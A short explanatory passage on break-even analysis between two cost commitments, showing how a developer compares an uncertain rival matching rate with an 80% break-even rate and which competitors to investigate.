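The break-even calculation works when one commitment has the higher F and the other has the higher R. If one commitment has both the higher F and the higher R, the other costs less at every matching rate. If the calculation gives a negative rate, the commitment with the lower F costs less even when nobody matches.

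The developer in this example cannot yet tell which commitment is cheaper, because its estimated range for the matching rate includes the break-even rate of 80%. It should find out more about the rivals that could take the most business from it, since a firm answer from one close competitor may narrow the range more than better information about several distant ones. If a single rival that doesn't match could take all the business at stake, the developer should compare 80% with the chance that all its rivals match, instead of with the average matching rate.
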